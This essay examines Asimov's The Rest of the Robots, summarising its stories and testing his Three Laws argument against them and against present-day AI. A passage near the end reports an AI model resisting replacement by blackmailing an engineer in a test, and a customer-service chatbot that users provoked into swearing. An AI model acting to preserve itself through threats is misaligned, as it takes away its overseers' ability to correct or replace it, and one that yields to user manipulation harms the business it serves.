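# Isaac Asimov's The Rest of the Robots and the robot stories left out of I, Robot

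## What is The Rest of the Robots, and why were its stories not in I, Robot?

*The Rest of the Robots* is a book by Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), the Russian-born American biochemist whose stories gave science fiction its best-known rules for robots. It contains eight short stories and two novels, with introductions by Asimov in between. Doubleday published it on 20 November 1964, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rest of the Robots*, a brief notice that recommended the book to collectors.

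*The Rest of the Robots*, published in 1964, gathers the robot stories that were not in *I, Robot*, Asimov's December 1950 collection of nine. Six of its eight short stories and both of its novels first appeared in print after *I, Robot*. The other two stories date from 1942, so Asimov could have included them in the earlier book but did not.

Asimov started out writing for the American science-fiction magazines. The one that mattered most to him was *Astounding Science-Fiction*, whose editor, John W. Campbell Jr., encouraged and advised him before beginning to buy his work, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*. Stories that Campbell rejected went elsewhere, including Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid and the little girl who loves it. In his 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, Asimov, who says he keeps meticulous records, dates the start of the story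 to 10 June 1939. Frederik Pohl printed it in *Super Science Stories* for September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", a title Asimov hated.

Most of the robot stories after it share a background. The company United States Robots and Mechanical Men (U.S. Robots) makes the robots and leases them out. Each robot thinks with a positronic brain, a sponge of platinum and iridium in which positrons mark out the paths of thought as they appear and vanish. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) cheerfully admits that he does not know how this works. When a robot misbehaves, the problem usually goes to Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist (a specialist in the behaviour of robot minds), or to Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, who test new models in the field.

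### The Three Laws

In Asimov's stories, U.S. Robots builds the Three Laws of Robotics into every positronic brain. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

The First Law's ban on standing by is easy to overlook, but it requires Asimov's robots to go in after a drowning person. A robot forbidden only to injure people could watch them drown. In "Little Lost Robot", one of the stories in *I, Robot*, Asimov removed that half of the law and built the plot on the consequences.

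All three Laws first appeared together in "Runaround" (Asimov, 1942), published in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. In the story, a robot named Speedy is sent across Mercury to fetch selenium from a pool in a hazardous spot. The order was casual and Speedy's Third Law is unusually strong, so he keeps circling the pool at the distance where the pull of the order and the push of self-protection cancel out. Asimov calls the strength of a Law or an order in a positronic brain its potential. The stronger potential wins in a conflict, but Speedy's two are equal, and he keeps circling until Powell puts his own life in danger and so brings in the First Law. Asimov remarked in 1964, with some relief, that he could always find another angle in the Laws' sixty-one words.

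Asimov and Campbell each credited the other with the Three Laws of Robotics. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov said that Campbell formulated all three in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought them already implicit in the robot stories, beginning with "Strange Playfellow". Kirkus Reviews' *Isaac Asimov and the Three Laws of Robotics* adds that Asimov had come to pitch a story about a telepathic robot. That story became "Liar!" (May 1941), which contains the First Law but not the other two. The two men's accounts fit together well enough, since the robots already behaved as if under rules and Campbell put those rules into words. Asimov dedicated *I, Robot* to him as the man who "godfathered the robots".

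### What went into which book

Gnome Press, a small firm run by Martin Greenberg, published *I, Robot*. Asimov picked eight stories that had appeared in *Astounding*, added "Robbie" under its proper title, and tied the nine together with a new frame in which a reporter interviews Susan Calvin at seventy-five. (The book's own title came from a 1939 story by Eando Binder. Asimov admired the story and objected to borrowing its name.)

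Gnome let *I, Robot* go out of print, and Doubleday reissued it in 1963. *The Rest of the Robots* came out a year later and left out those nine stories because they were back in the shops. Asimov explains in a footnote that he has left *I, Robot* out of "this otherwise definitive collection of my robot stories", and says the discerning reader will now understand the title. The new book has four parts, the last named after the detective in the two novels.

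| Part | Contents | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The Coming of the Robots | "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" | *Amazing Stories*, February 1942 |
| | "Victory Unintentional" | *Super Science Stories*, August 1942 |
| The Laws of Robotics | "First Law" | *Fantastic Universe*, October 1956 |
| | "Let's Get Together" | *Infinity*, February 1957 |
| Susan Calvin | "Satisfaction Guaranteed" | *Amazing Stories*, April 1951 |
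| | "Risk" | *Astounding*, May 1955 |
| | "Lenny" | *Infinity*, January 1958 |
| | "Galley Slave" | *Galaxy*, December 1957 |
| Lije Baley | *The Caves of Steel* | *Galaxy*, October–December 1953 |
| | *The Naked Sun* | *Astounding*, October–December 1956 |

The copyright page of the British Panther paperback mistakenly lists "Satisfaction Guaranteed" as published in the January 1951 issue of *Super Science Stories*.

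Eight of these ten works were left out of I, Robot only because they came out after it. The two stories from 1942 must have been left out for another reason, since they had been in print for eight years when Asimov made his selection.

In 1964 Asimov wrote that neither "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" nor "Victory Unintentional" "represented the mainstream of my thinking", unlike "Robbie", where he felt he had started correctly. That may be why he left them out of *I, Robot* in 1950, but he made the remark fourteen years later, to introduce the next group of stories, and did not connect it with the earlier choice. Other explanations are also guesses, based on the stories' contents and where they were published. Eight of the nine chosen stories came from *Astounding* and neither of these did, but "Robbie" did not either. The aliens in "Victory Unintentional" would have fit poorly in Calvin's reminiscences,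 but "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" has no aliens and is full of U.S. Robots employees.

### A robot lost in Virginia

"Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" is a farce. The U.S. Robots plant at Petersboro, Virginia, ships six AL-series robots to the Moon, but only five arrive. The sixth, AL-76, is loose on Earth, the first robot ever to escape into the outside world, and the company panics. Its engineers designed AL-76 to run a Disinto, the story's word for a disintegrator, and equipped its brain only for lunar surroundings. A company mathematician warns that on Earth it will meet a flood of sense impressions it wasn't prepared for, and that no one can predict what it will do.

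AL-76 believes that it is on the Moon and that something has gone badly wrong there, because the sky isn't black and people are walking about without space suits. People run when they see the robot, and one man shoots before running. Asimov called this sort of reaction the Frankenstein complex, the fear that a created being must turn on its maker. Eventually AL-76 comes upon Randolph Payne, who mends household appliances in a shack in the woods, away from his wife. Payne has heard that robots cannot harm people. He works out what this one is and starts thinking about the reward.

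Payne invents orders from the robot's superior to keep it there. AL-76 only wants to get back to work, and since nobody can tell it where its Disinto is, it builds one from Payne's dead radios, a refrigerator, old engines and a lot of wire, then asks for a flashlight.

Payne telephones the plant, but the manager, Sam Tobe, has been getting up to fourteen false sightings a day and hangs up on him. Three hours pass before Tobe wonders how the caller knew the robot's serial number. Meanwhile, a neighbour has seen AL-76 at work and told the sheriff that it has killed Payne. About seventy armed men are closing in on the clearing when the robot throws the switch. Seventy-five trees, two barns, three cows and the top three quarters of a mountain vanish.

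No human is harmed. The posse flees, and Payne ends up in a treetop, thinking about lynch mobs, lawsuits and his wife. He screams at the robot to smash the machine and forget that he ever had anything to do with it. AL-76 calmly does both. The company's men search the rubble and find that this Disinto ran on two flashlight batteries, while the ones on the Moon need more than a million volts. Because the robot obeyed the order to forget, nobody will ever learn how this one worked.

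Just before the smashing, the narrator remarks that Payne does not know that a robot always obeys a human order unless carrying it out would endanger another human. In the 1964 book's text, this is the Second Law with its exception, in a story published a month before "Runaround". It would still be a stretch to call AL-76 the origin of the Laws. If the talk with Campbell took place in December 1940, Asimov had known the rules for about a year by the time either magazine went on sale. The version in AL-76 is also incomplete, since it has no Third Law and no duty to prevent harm that the robot did not cause.

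Still, the ending depends on AL-76's obedience. AL-76 smashes its disintegrator when Payne tells it to, even though he doesn't own the robot, has lied to it since they met, and is shouting out of fright, not expecting it to listen. It obeys because he is human and smashing the disintegrator endangers nobody, and U.S. Robots loses an enormously valuable invention. AL-76 seems much less reliable at protecting humans. It fires the home-made disintegrator across inhabited country after assuring Payne that a baby could handle it, and it is mostly luck that nobody is hurt.

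### Three robots on Jupiter

"Victory Unintentional" has cleverer robots and a better joke. It is a sequel to "Not Final!" (October 1941), an Asimov story without robots in which human colonists on Jupiter's moon Ganymede make radio contact with the inhabitants of Jupiter and find them murderously hostile. The Jovians can't leave their planet in a ship made of ordinary matter, because its hull couldn't hold their dense atmosphere against the vacuum of space, but a force field could. The humans need to know whether the Jovians have one, and because no person would survive the visit, they send three robots, ZZ One, ZZ Two and ZZ Three.

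U.S. Robots has made the three robots squat, six-legged and almost indestructible. Their ship is deliberately not airtight, because they need neither air nor warmth. When they arrive, the Jovians attack them with a heat ray, then with liquid oxygen (which kills a Jovian), then with high-tension electricity. The robots watch the attacks with interest and take notes. ZZ One, the simplest of the three, is the first to suggest that the Jovians might be trying to destroy them.

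After thirty hours an interpreter arrives, using the click code that Jupiter and Ganymede have worked out over twenty-five years. He calls the people of Ganymede vermin and orders the robots to leave, but they stay. The Jovians can neither hurt the robots nor drive them off, so they save face by pretending to want them there and give them a tour to show how hopeless resistance would be.

It works on the robots. A "small town" has ten million inhabitants and several times the war potential of all Ganymede. But the Jovians are also watching their guests. ZZ One wades into an ammonia lake, kills a monster with a slap, drags it out and apologises for killing it. He gets out of a car through its side, stirs molten metal with his hand, and kills a row of microscope specimens by looking at them, because the robots see by gamma rays at close range. Finally the Jovians display a working force field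 and promise to attack Ganymede within the year. The robots start for home convinced that the human race is finished.

Then the Jovian official who has been showing them round asks how their ship can stand the vacuum without a force field. ZZ Three explains that the ship isn't airtight and that the three of them are comfortable in a vacuum at absolute zero. The Jovian hurries away and returns three hours later, grovelling, to offer eternal peace. ZZ Three realizes only once they are in space that the robots had never mentioned they were robots. The Jovians had taken them for human beings and assumed that all other humans were the same.

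Nobody in the story names the Three Laws, but the ZZ robots plainly follow something close to them. ZZ Three's voice trembles at the idea of harm to a human. The robots also have specific instructions to disregard Jovian orders, which fits the later wording badly, because the Second Law covers only orders from human beings and they should hardly need such instructions. The protection of life also covers only humans. When ZZ One asks whether they could destroy the force-field laboratory, ZZ Three objects only that it wouldn't help. Their gentleness towards the Jovians comes instead from their designers, who were nervous of such strong machines and left out all capacity for annoyance.

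The robots don't trick anyone either. Their masters never told them to keep secrets, so they answer whatever the Jovians ask, even about the metals in their own bodies. The robots would have done anything to save mankind but had concluded that nothing could. They save it by accident, because no Jovian asks whether they are human.

### Editions, and two more missing stories

The novels fill most of the Doubleday hardback's 556 pages. According to SF Encyclopedia, the short stories came out separately in 1966 as *Eight Stories from the Rest of the Robots*. The 1968 Panther paperback also dropped the novels but kept the original title, so two different books share the same name. *The Complete Robot* (1982) collects thirty-one stories, including all eight short stories from the 1964 book and everything in *I, Robot* except the frame story. It groups them mainly by kind of robot or recurring characters.

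Twelve of the thirty-one stories date from after 1964. Two older stories are also in neither of the earlier books, so "otherwise definitive" is a slight exaggeration. "Someday" (1956), about an old machine that tells stories to children, had already appeared in another Asimov collection, *Earth Is Room Enough*. "Sally" (1953) is about a farm for retired cars with positronic motors that can kill a man. Asimov conceded in 1982 that the Three Laws seem to be missing from "Sally" and that its cars come close to the menacing robots he had grown tired of as a young reader, but he supposed he was allowed to write such a story now and then.

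## What do Asimov's introductions argue, and do the stories bear them out?

Asimov wrote a long introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, introduced the later parts separately, and added short headnotes to individual stories. Most of his argument is in the front introduction and the one to Part Two. He begins with *Frankenstein*, and Kirkus Reviews summed up the idea behind his robots as "anti-Frankenstein".

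### Faust and the safety valve

Asimov opens with a joke at Percy Shelley's expense, describing a great poet whose wife also writes a little, and whose work is far less well known than her one novel. In the summer of 1816, the Shelleys (not yet married) and Lord Byron were at Lake Geneva, talking about whether electricity could create life. Luigi Galvani had made dead frogs' muscles twitch by touching them with two metals. Alessandro Volta had since shown that the current didn't need living tissue, but the public still connected electricity with life. All three planned to write a fantasy on the subject, but only Mary finished hers, *Frankenstein*, which came out in 1818.

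Asimov reads *Frankenstein* as a new version of the Faust legend, in which a scholar makes a deal with the devil Mephistopheles to gain forbidden knowledge. Victor Frankenstein makes his own Mephistopheles. In the early nineteenth century, this was a religious offence. Science might put life into dead matter, but only God could make a soul, so Frankenstein could at most produce an intelligence without one, and he deserved punishment for trying.

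This fear weakened as the industrial revolution went on and people came to expect a utopia from science. The First World War then brought new explosives, aircraft to drop them behind the lines, and poison gas. After that, Asimov writes, the evil scientist, or at best the foolishly sacrilegious one, became a stock character. His main example is *R.U.R.*, a 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that gave English the word "robot". In the play, the inventor Rossum has discovered how to make artificial men as workers. Human beings lose their motivation and stop having children, statesmen use the robots in war, and finally the robots rebel and destroy what is left of mankind.

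Science fiction got its own magazines in the 1920s, and their writers adopted Čapek's ending. Asimov started reading the magazines in the 1930s and grew tired of the plot in which robots were created and destroyed their creator. He shows how tired he became by writing that plot out three times in a row.

Asimov accepts that knowledge is dangerous, but instead of giving it up he suggests using it as a barrier against the dangers it brings. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. He sees a robot as one more artifact, no more sacrilegious than the others. If it can imitate human thought, engineers must have designed that thought, and they will have built safeguards into it. "The safety may not be perfect (what is?)", he writes, but it will be as complete as people can make it. So none of his robots would "turn stupidly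 on his creator" to show Faust's crime and punishment one more time.

*Frankenstein* need not be read as a Faust story. In *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, a thesis on religion and *I, Robot*, Katie Googe (2017) contrasts Frankenstein, who runs away as soon as he sees his creature, with God, who looks at his creation and calls it good. On this reading, Frankenstein goes wrong by abandoning the creature, not by making it. Googe also notes that Mary Shelley publicly described the story as one about a human being mocking the Creator's work, so Asimov's reading had good support. But even in Asimov's own summary of the plot, the monster finds no place in human society and turns on the scientist out of misery, which a safety valve would not have prevented.

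The Frankenstein complex is part of the same argument. Asimov says the robot in his early stories was a harmless, comic figure, victimised by people who insisted it was dangerous. His example is "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", in which the law even forbids robots on Earth outside the company's licensed factories.

Calling the fear of robots a complex makes it sound like an illness, which seems hasty, because the locals in Asimov's example have reason to be afraid. He describes the early robots as incapable of harming people shortly after conceding that no safeguard is perfect, and the robot in the example goes on to remove most of a mountain.

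### What Asimov claimed for the Laws

In the introduction to Part Two, Asimov admits that he didn't invent the well-behaved robot. In Book XVIII of the *Iliad* the lame smith-god Hephaistos limps out to meet a visitor, supported by maids made of gold who can think, speak, spin and weave. Asimov counts them as robots, which puts him second in the field by about 2,500 years. His own "Robbie" follows the same pattern, since the nursemaid wants only to do the job it was designed for. Does an automobile want to fly, he asks, or a light bulb want to type letters? (The comparison would be more reassuring if cars and light bulbs wanted anything.)

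Asimov does claim credit for the word "robotics". It seemed to him as natural as "physics", and he was surprised to find it in neither the second nor the third edition of Webster's Unabridged. He also seems to take credit for the Three Laws, since he writes of "what I called" the Three Laws and does not name Campbell, whom he credited elsewhere.

Asimov says the Laws did more than anything else to change robot stories. According to him, the old kind of robot had become rare in the better magazines because it would break the First Law, and many writers took the Laws for granted without quoting them. There is some evidence for this. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Roger Clarke, 1993), a two-part analysis for engineers, quotes a 1944 story by Lester del Rey in which robots have unquestioning obedience built in. But writers still produced stories about dangerous machines. Asimov himself had written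 about murderous cars in "Sally", and the June 1965 issue of *Galaxy* that reviewed *The Rest of the Robots* also carried Roger Zelazny's "Devil Car" (1965), in which self-driving cars have gone wild and kill people.

Asimov had heard that if he was remembered at all, it would be for the Laws. This bothered him, because he thought of himself as a scientist and the Laws were "the non-existent basis of a non-existent science". Still, he hoped that something like them might exist one day, which would be a triumph for him, though probably after his death.

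Asimov also explains in Part Two that the Laws were useful to him as a writer because they had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts that new stories needed. This is in slight tension with the front introduction, which argues that safeguards keep robots from going wrong. The two positions are compatible, since Asimov never promised that the safeguards would be perfect, but the Laws don't always work smoothly in the stories.

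### The headnotes and Algis Budrys

The headnotes are lighter in tone. Asimov recalls in the one for "Let's Get Together" that a magazine of nude photographs once reprinted the story, and he wonders why, since it contains no sex and no women. He confesses in his introduction to the Susan Calvin stories that he has fallen in love with Calvin, a forbidding robopsychologist who is much more like the popular idea of a robot than any of his robots are.

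Algis Budrys, who reviewed the book for *Galaxy*, called it "a fine book of entertainment" and told anyone with a permanent library to buy it next, but he was annoyed by the growing habit of filling collections with the author's notes. He argued that a living author's stories are presumably new to the reader and can win him over by themselves, and that if the author is dead, someone else should do the explaining. He thought Asimov's notes sucked the juice out of some very lively writing and made the book read like a memorial. "A man should not declaim at his own funeral", he wrote. Asimov had invited the comparison by saying in an afterword that he had written no fiction of consequence since the summer of 1958.

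The complaint fits the introductions better than the headnotes, which are mostly jokes and anecdotes. It didn't put Budrys off the book for long, and in February 1966 he named it "the single most useful publishing idea of the year".

### Donovan's story

Asimov promised that none of his robots would turn stupidly on its creator. That promise should be easy to test on the two stories he placed under the heading "The Laws of Robotics".

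"First Law" is a few pages long. Mike Donovan, the field tester, is bored in a bar and announces that he once knew a robot that disobeyed the First Law. Everyone knows this is impossible, so they stop talking. Donovan regrets it at once and tries to tell a different story, but the others bang their beer mugs until he goes on.

Donovan says it happened on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, where the base had three new MA-model robots, Emma One, Two and Three. They could find their way home through the terrible storms. Emma Two began hiding in corners and then wandered off. Later, a storm came early and forced Donovan to land his air car ten miles from the base. As he ran for home, a storm pup, the most vicious animal on Titan, closed in on him. Emma Two appeared out of the snow, and Donovan ordered it to get the pup and then take him back to base. The robot begged him not to shoot, scooped up the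 pup and ran off with it, leaving him to die.

The storm ended within half an hour and Donovan got home. Emma Two came in two hours after him, and the pup turned out to be its child. They named it Emma Junior. Donovan turns his eyes upward and asks what the First Law is compared with mother love.

Donovan is plainly making it up. Asimov has him "thinking rapidly" as he starts, then ordering another beer while he wonders what comes next. MacFarlane, a listener who has spent half his life in robotics, has never heard of an MA series, whose initials also spell "Ma". Donovan replies that the company took it off the assembly lines right afterwards. Before MacFarlane can ask, he adds that the robots' wonderful direction-finders have vanished from the market too, then coughs and says they are a military secret.

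Asimov hints in his introduction that "First Law" should not be taken seriously, saying that Donovan is telling the story and "I am not responsible for him". According to TV Tropes' *First Law*, he said again in *The Complete Robot* that nobody should take it seriously. A cover blurb reproduced on Asimov Reviews nevertheless misrepresents the book by listing the desertion on Titan as fact, alongside the offences of two other robots, followed by the question of why the robots hated man.

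Donovan's story about Emma Two is a lie told in a bar, so it doesn't count against Asimov's promise. It even supports the promise a little, because Donovan is talking to robotics people and a broken First Law is the tallest story he can think of. Even if the story were true, Emma Two would still differ from the robots in the old magazine stories, because it attacks nobody. It breaks only the part of the law that forbids standing by while a human comes to harm, and it has a reason for doing so.

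### A bomb in ten pieces

"Let's Get Together" (Asimov, 1957) is a much less comfortable story. The Cold War has lasted a hundred years and settled into a stalemate between two sides known as We and They. Elias Lynn runs the American government's Bureau of Robotics in Cheyenne. Breckenridge, a young Security agent back from nearly a year in Moscow, tells him that They have smuggled ten humanoid robots into the United States. Each robot looks exactly like a particular person, has that person's memory and personality, and carries a piece of a bomb. The pieces are harmless separately, but the bomb will go off if the ten robots come together.

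The men in Washington guess that the target is New York. Lynn suspects that They may only want the Americans to panic and waste their research effort on a hunt. He suggests doing nothing, but no politician can accept that. Breckenridge has a better-sounding plan, which he sums up as "Let's get together and we'll lick Them". The best scientists in every field will meet in Cheyenne and invent a device that can tell a robot's brain from a human one.

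Lynn eventually realises what his own words imply. American scientists regularly visit the other side. If They have kept ten of these visitors and sent back copies, the robots will come together at the conference and form the bomb, in a room with five hundred of the country's best minds. He puts Cheyenne under martial law and holds Breckenridge at gunpoint until he can X-ray the guests as they arrive. Two hours later he hears that ten of the scientists have blown up on their way there, one in an aircraft over the Amazon and another in a monorail, killing twenty people. Lynn realises that only someone with a built-in radio could have warned them, and shoots Breckenridge. Machine oil comes out of Breckenridge's neck, showing that he was an eleventh robot.

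The Three Laws do not appear in this story, though it has positronic brains and its main character is the country's chief roboticist. When he learns that robots are carrying a bomb around the United States, he objects only that They can't be so far ahead in building humanoids. It never occurs to him that a robot couldn't do such a thing. The Laws can't be in force unmentioned either, since these robots blow themselves up among passengers as soon as they get the signal.

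Technically, Asimov's promise that robots will not turn on their creators holds even here. The robots do exactly what their creators want, and destroy themselves rather than be examined, but their creators want to kill people. A knife's hilt protects only the person holding the knife. Asimov had noticed this danger in *R.U.R.*, where, by his own summary, statesmen use the robots in war before the robots rebel. His answer to Čapek addresses the rebellion but not the use of robots in war.

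Asimov's robots usually come from U.S. Robots, a company with good reason to reassure the public. In "Let's Get Together" two rival governments build them, and a government may have reasons to leave out the First Law. Asimov leaves open the possibility that either side would do this. Lynn's bureau is testing five humanoids of its own, and nobody mentions what rules they follow. When the Secretary of Security says that They would destroy a city if it meant final victory, he adds "Wouldn't we", and a colleague cuts him off.

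A University of Michigan page on Asimov attributes all the evil in his robot stories to human beings, who misuse the robots and pervert the Laws. That is nearly true of this story, but the Laws don't appear in it. So the part of the book named after the Laws consists of one story in which a man lies about them and one that leaves them out. Asimov may have put these two together only because they were left over after he had grouped the Calvin stories and the novels.

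Clarke considers the legal side of this gap. He writes that the Laws could protect people only if it were illegal to make a robot without them and robots refused to help build one. Two hostile powers have nobody to enforce such a ban. Even if both sides installed the Laws word for word, that might not be enough, because the designers also decide what a robot recognises as a human being, a weakness Asimov used in a later novel. The designers could have given all eleven robots a perfect First Law and a definition of "human" that left out Americans.

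### Can engineers build the banister?

Even if everyone who builds robots wants them to be safe, Asimov's argument gives a good reason to expect that they will try to make them safe, but doesn't show that they will succeed. A banister's purpose is easy to state, and anyone can test one by leaning on it. "Do not let a human being come to harm" is a much harder specification, and most of Clarke's analysis is about why.

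Almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that took the First Law literally could hardly move. It has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Robbie, for example, saves a little girl from a tractor by snatching her up so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. The First Law also gives a robot no way to tell good people from bad, so it might have to restrain an innocent man who is defending himself, to keep his attacker from harm. Clarke thinks Asimov never settled whether a robot ordered to wait would still act on the Laws. If it wouldn't, a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

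Clarke writes down the extra rules that the stories seem to take for granted, which brings the total from three laws to seven, and he doesn't think seven would be enough. He concludes that the stories disprove Asimov's starting idea that rules can reliably constrain robots.

That is a little unfair to Asimov, who had promised only the best safety that people could manage. He also needed robots that went wrong, because a story about a robot that did its job without trouble would not have sold, so his plots can't show how often such rules would fail. Clarke's better points don't depend on the plots. Someone would still have to define "harm" and "human" for a real machine, and then check that the machine had the definitions right.

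The computer scientist Cal Newport applied the stories to present-day AI in a *New Yorker* essay in June 2025. His blog post summarising the essay, *Why Can't We Tame AI*, begins with two chatbots that misbehaved. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 invented company emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail him. The delivery firm DPD had to shut down parts of its customer-service chatbot after users got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was.

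Developers try to prevent such things with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Newport thinks this is fairly similar to Asimov's built-in laws, though he admits the comparison is loose.

Asimov's engineers know what rule they have put into the brain, and trouble starts when it applies to a case that nobody foresaw. Speedy, for example, obeys his Laws perfectly as he circles the pool. A model trained on people's preferences picks up tendencies from examples instead of being given a rule, so a chatbot that resorts to blackmail may never have learned the rule its makers had in mind. Newport is more convincing on *I, Robot* itself, where almost every plot comes from an odd case in which the Laws produce puzzling or upsetting behaviour. He concludes that humanlike behaviour is easier to program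 than humanlike ethics. If so, today's engineers are worse off than Asimov's, who could at least be sure that the safeguard was in the machine.

Some AI companies now publish rules for their systems all the same. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2026 version, explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, resembles the Laws in that a model should normally follow instructions, but only within firm boundaries. The differences are larger than this similarity. The Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to what people intend, whereas Asimov puts preventing harm first, and self-preservation is not among its five main values. OpenAI also expects its models to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and it has to train them to behave as the document describes,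 whereas Asimov's robots are built with the Laws in their brains.

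## How do the four Susan Calvin stories test the Three Laws?

The robots in Part Three of the book all have the Three Laws, unlike those in "Let's Get Together". Asimov had ended *I, Robot* by noting Susan Calvin's death at an advanced age, but he had fallen in love with her by then and couldn't help bringing her back for four more stories. She appears only briefly in the first.

### Tony and Claire Belmont

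In "Satisfaction Guaranteed", U.S. Robots wants to put robots into ordinary homes, where the law doesn't yet allow them. Larry Belmont, who works for the company, goes to Washington for three weeks to arrange official tests, and his wife Claire has to try out the first model in secret. The robot, TN-3 or Tony, looks like a tall, dark and handsome man. Calvin recites the First Law to Claire and tells her she has nothing to fear.

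Claire is terrified of Tony anyway, but he is sympathetic, and she soon tells him that her husband, Larry, doesn't think she has a brain. Larry wants a hostess like Gladys Claffern, who leads the local smart set. Tony sends Claire to the library for books on decorating, cosmetics and fashion, reads them as fast as he can turn the pages, and starts improving her hair and then the house, at the company's expense. Gladys later overhears Claire calling Tony "a dear" on a shop telephone and is insolent about it. When Claire tells him, he has her invite Gladys and her friends for his last evening.

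Just before the guests arrive, Tony takes Claire in his arms and says he doesn't want to leave. The doorbell rings before he can kiss her. The front curtains, closed fifteen minutes earlier, are now open, and the guests have seen the embrace. Claire enjoys their envy all evening. Then she remembers that Tony is a machine and cries all night.

Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, thinks it obvious that a robot can't be allowed to court the lady of the house. Calvin replies that Tony was obeying the First Law, which forbade him to stand by while Claire's sense of inadequacy harmed her. He showed her that she could stir passion even in a machine, and opened the curtains so that her rivals would see it. Calvin wants to rebuild the model for a different reason. She had overlooked that women can fall in love with machines that can't love them back.

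The First Law isn't limited to physical harm, so Tony's reading of it is reasonable. The cure works up to a point, since Larry is delighted, if slightly frightened, to come home to a wife he hardly recognises. But Bogert has a better case than Calvin allows. Claire screamed when Tony caught her as she fell off a ladder, and afterwards slept with a chair wedged against her bedroom door. If low self-esteem counts as harm, so do terror and hopeless love. Tony treated the first but caused the other two, and the First Law didn't require him to ask Claire whether she wanted the treatment. Calvin's oversight is odd, because a robot in "Liar!" had tried to spare her own feelings by falsely telling her that a colleague loved her.

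Tony also has a peculiar view of the Second Law. He tells Claire that "the extent of my obedience is for myself to determine", and that he serves her generously because she is kind, whereas he would do less for Gladys. The Second Law makes no such distinction. He may only be flattering Claire as part of the cure, but then he is misleading his owner about how he works. (Asimov says the story brought in an unusual number of letters, nearly all from young women who wrote wistfully about Tony. That is some support for Calvin's last point.)

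### Fifty-five pounds

"Risk" returns to Hyper Base, the research station of "Little Lost Robot", where engineers are learning to send things through hyperspace. Mice and a chimpanzee have come back alive but mindless, so a robot is at the controls of the first full-sized ship, the *Parsec*. Its only order is to seize the control bar, pull it back "firmly" and hold on until the ship has passed through hyperspace twice. The robot pulls the bar, but the ship doesn't move.

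The fault might correct itself at any moment. Because the solar system has moved since the engineers calculated the return journey, the ship would then come back somewhere unpredictable, if at all. The project's director wants to send one of the station's robots to find the fault. Calvin refuses and chooses Gerald Black, a young engineer who detests robots. She tells him that robots cost millions, that he is more expendable, and that he faces a court martial and prison on Mercury if he refuses.

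Black goes, in a rage, and discovers that the fault is the robot. The engineers designed the bar for people, and the robot, which is about ten times as strong, bent it with a firm pull and put the trigger out of place. Black disables the ship by stamping on a relay box and comes home a hero, planning to tell the world that U.S. Robots values its machines above human life. Calvin replies that the engineers should have asked for a pull of fifty-five pounds. She sent Black because a man can be told to "find out what's wrong," while nobody could have given a robot precise orders for finding an unknown fault. She let him believe she was only saving money so that he would be angry and therefore less afraid.

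The robot on the *Parsec* obeyed the Second Law perfectly, but it was built with superhuman strength and the engineers gave it an order that only made sense for a person of ordinary strength. Calvin's remedy works for the bar because somebody knew the right number, but she admits that it can't work for a fault nobody has identified. Her claim that robots have no ingenuity is hard to reconcile with AL-76 and its home-made disintegrator. AI agents now take orders about as open-ended as Calvin's example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Google's AI Co-scientist as managing research from generating hypotheses to designing experiments.

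On his way to the ship, Black makes up three laws for Calvin. She must protect robots first and the company's interests second, and give a human being "passing consideration" if neither suffers by it. This is unfair to her motives, but she does risk Black's mind. She also doesn't tell him her guess that the robot is to blame, because she doesn't want to prejudice him. A robot could hardly have sent Black into that danger, because the First Law would have stopped it.

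### Lenny breaks an arm

"Lenny" begins with a public tour of U.S. Robots, which the company hopes will make people less afraid of robots and attract a few visitors to robotics research. A sixteen-year-old on the tour idly plays with a keyboard that a technician has left switched on, not knowing that it is feeding the design of a new boron-mining robot, the LNE model, into a computer. When the prototype is finished and a technician asks how it is, it answers "Da, da, da, goo" and puts a finger in its mouth.

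The random instructions have wiped out most of the higher functions of the robot's brain. Bogert wants to dismantle it because he sees no use for a robot that can't do a job. Calvin names it Lenny, takes it to her laboratory and spends about a month teaching it to raise its hand and say a few words. Then Charles Randow, a young computing technician, lets himself in with a stolen key to settle a bet about whether Lenny can talk. When Lenny doesn't answer him, he pretends to throw a punch. Lenny knocks his arm aside and breaks it, and the "Robot out of control" alarm goes off for the first time in the company's history.

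Alfred Lanning, the research director, had been complaining that the public should know by now that the Three Laws are a perfect safeguard. He concludes that Lenny lacks the First Law and must be destroyed. Calvin has studied Lenny's brain and knows that the First Law is there. Lenny was defending itself, as the Third Law requires. Lanning points out that the Third Law gives way when a human would be hurt, but Lenny didn't know its own strength or how easily a human arm breaks.

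Calvin then bases a proposal on the accident. U.S. Robots designs each robot for one job, so if customers want beryllium instead of boron, the boron miners are scrap. In teaching Lenny, she has found ways to create new pathways in a positronic brain. The company could therefore sell robots with only the basic pathways and let them learn a job, and later a different one. Bogert objects that nobody could ever trust the First Law in a robot that starts out as ignorant as Lenny. "Exactly," says Calvin. "Advertise the fact." She thinks a little danger would attract better researchers than a good salary, and she is willing to put the new institute on the Moon.

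Calvin is right that Lenny did not disobey the First Law. A robot can only avoid harm that it can foresee, and this applies to finished robots too (a murderer exploits this in *The Naked Sun*). She is also right that a robot unable to learn is of limited use. But her defence of Lenny strengthens Bogert's objection. She had examined the brain and found the First Law intact, yet Lenny still broke Randow's arm. With a learning robot, then, somebody has to check both that the Law is there and what the robot knows about people, such as whether it has learned that their arms can break. That knowledge depends on its teachers and is different for every robot. Calvin's only answer is to keep the danger away from the public while researchers work on it, which is sensible but concedes Bogert's point.

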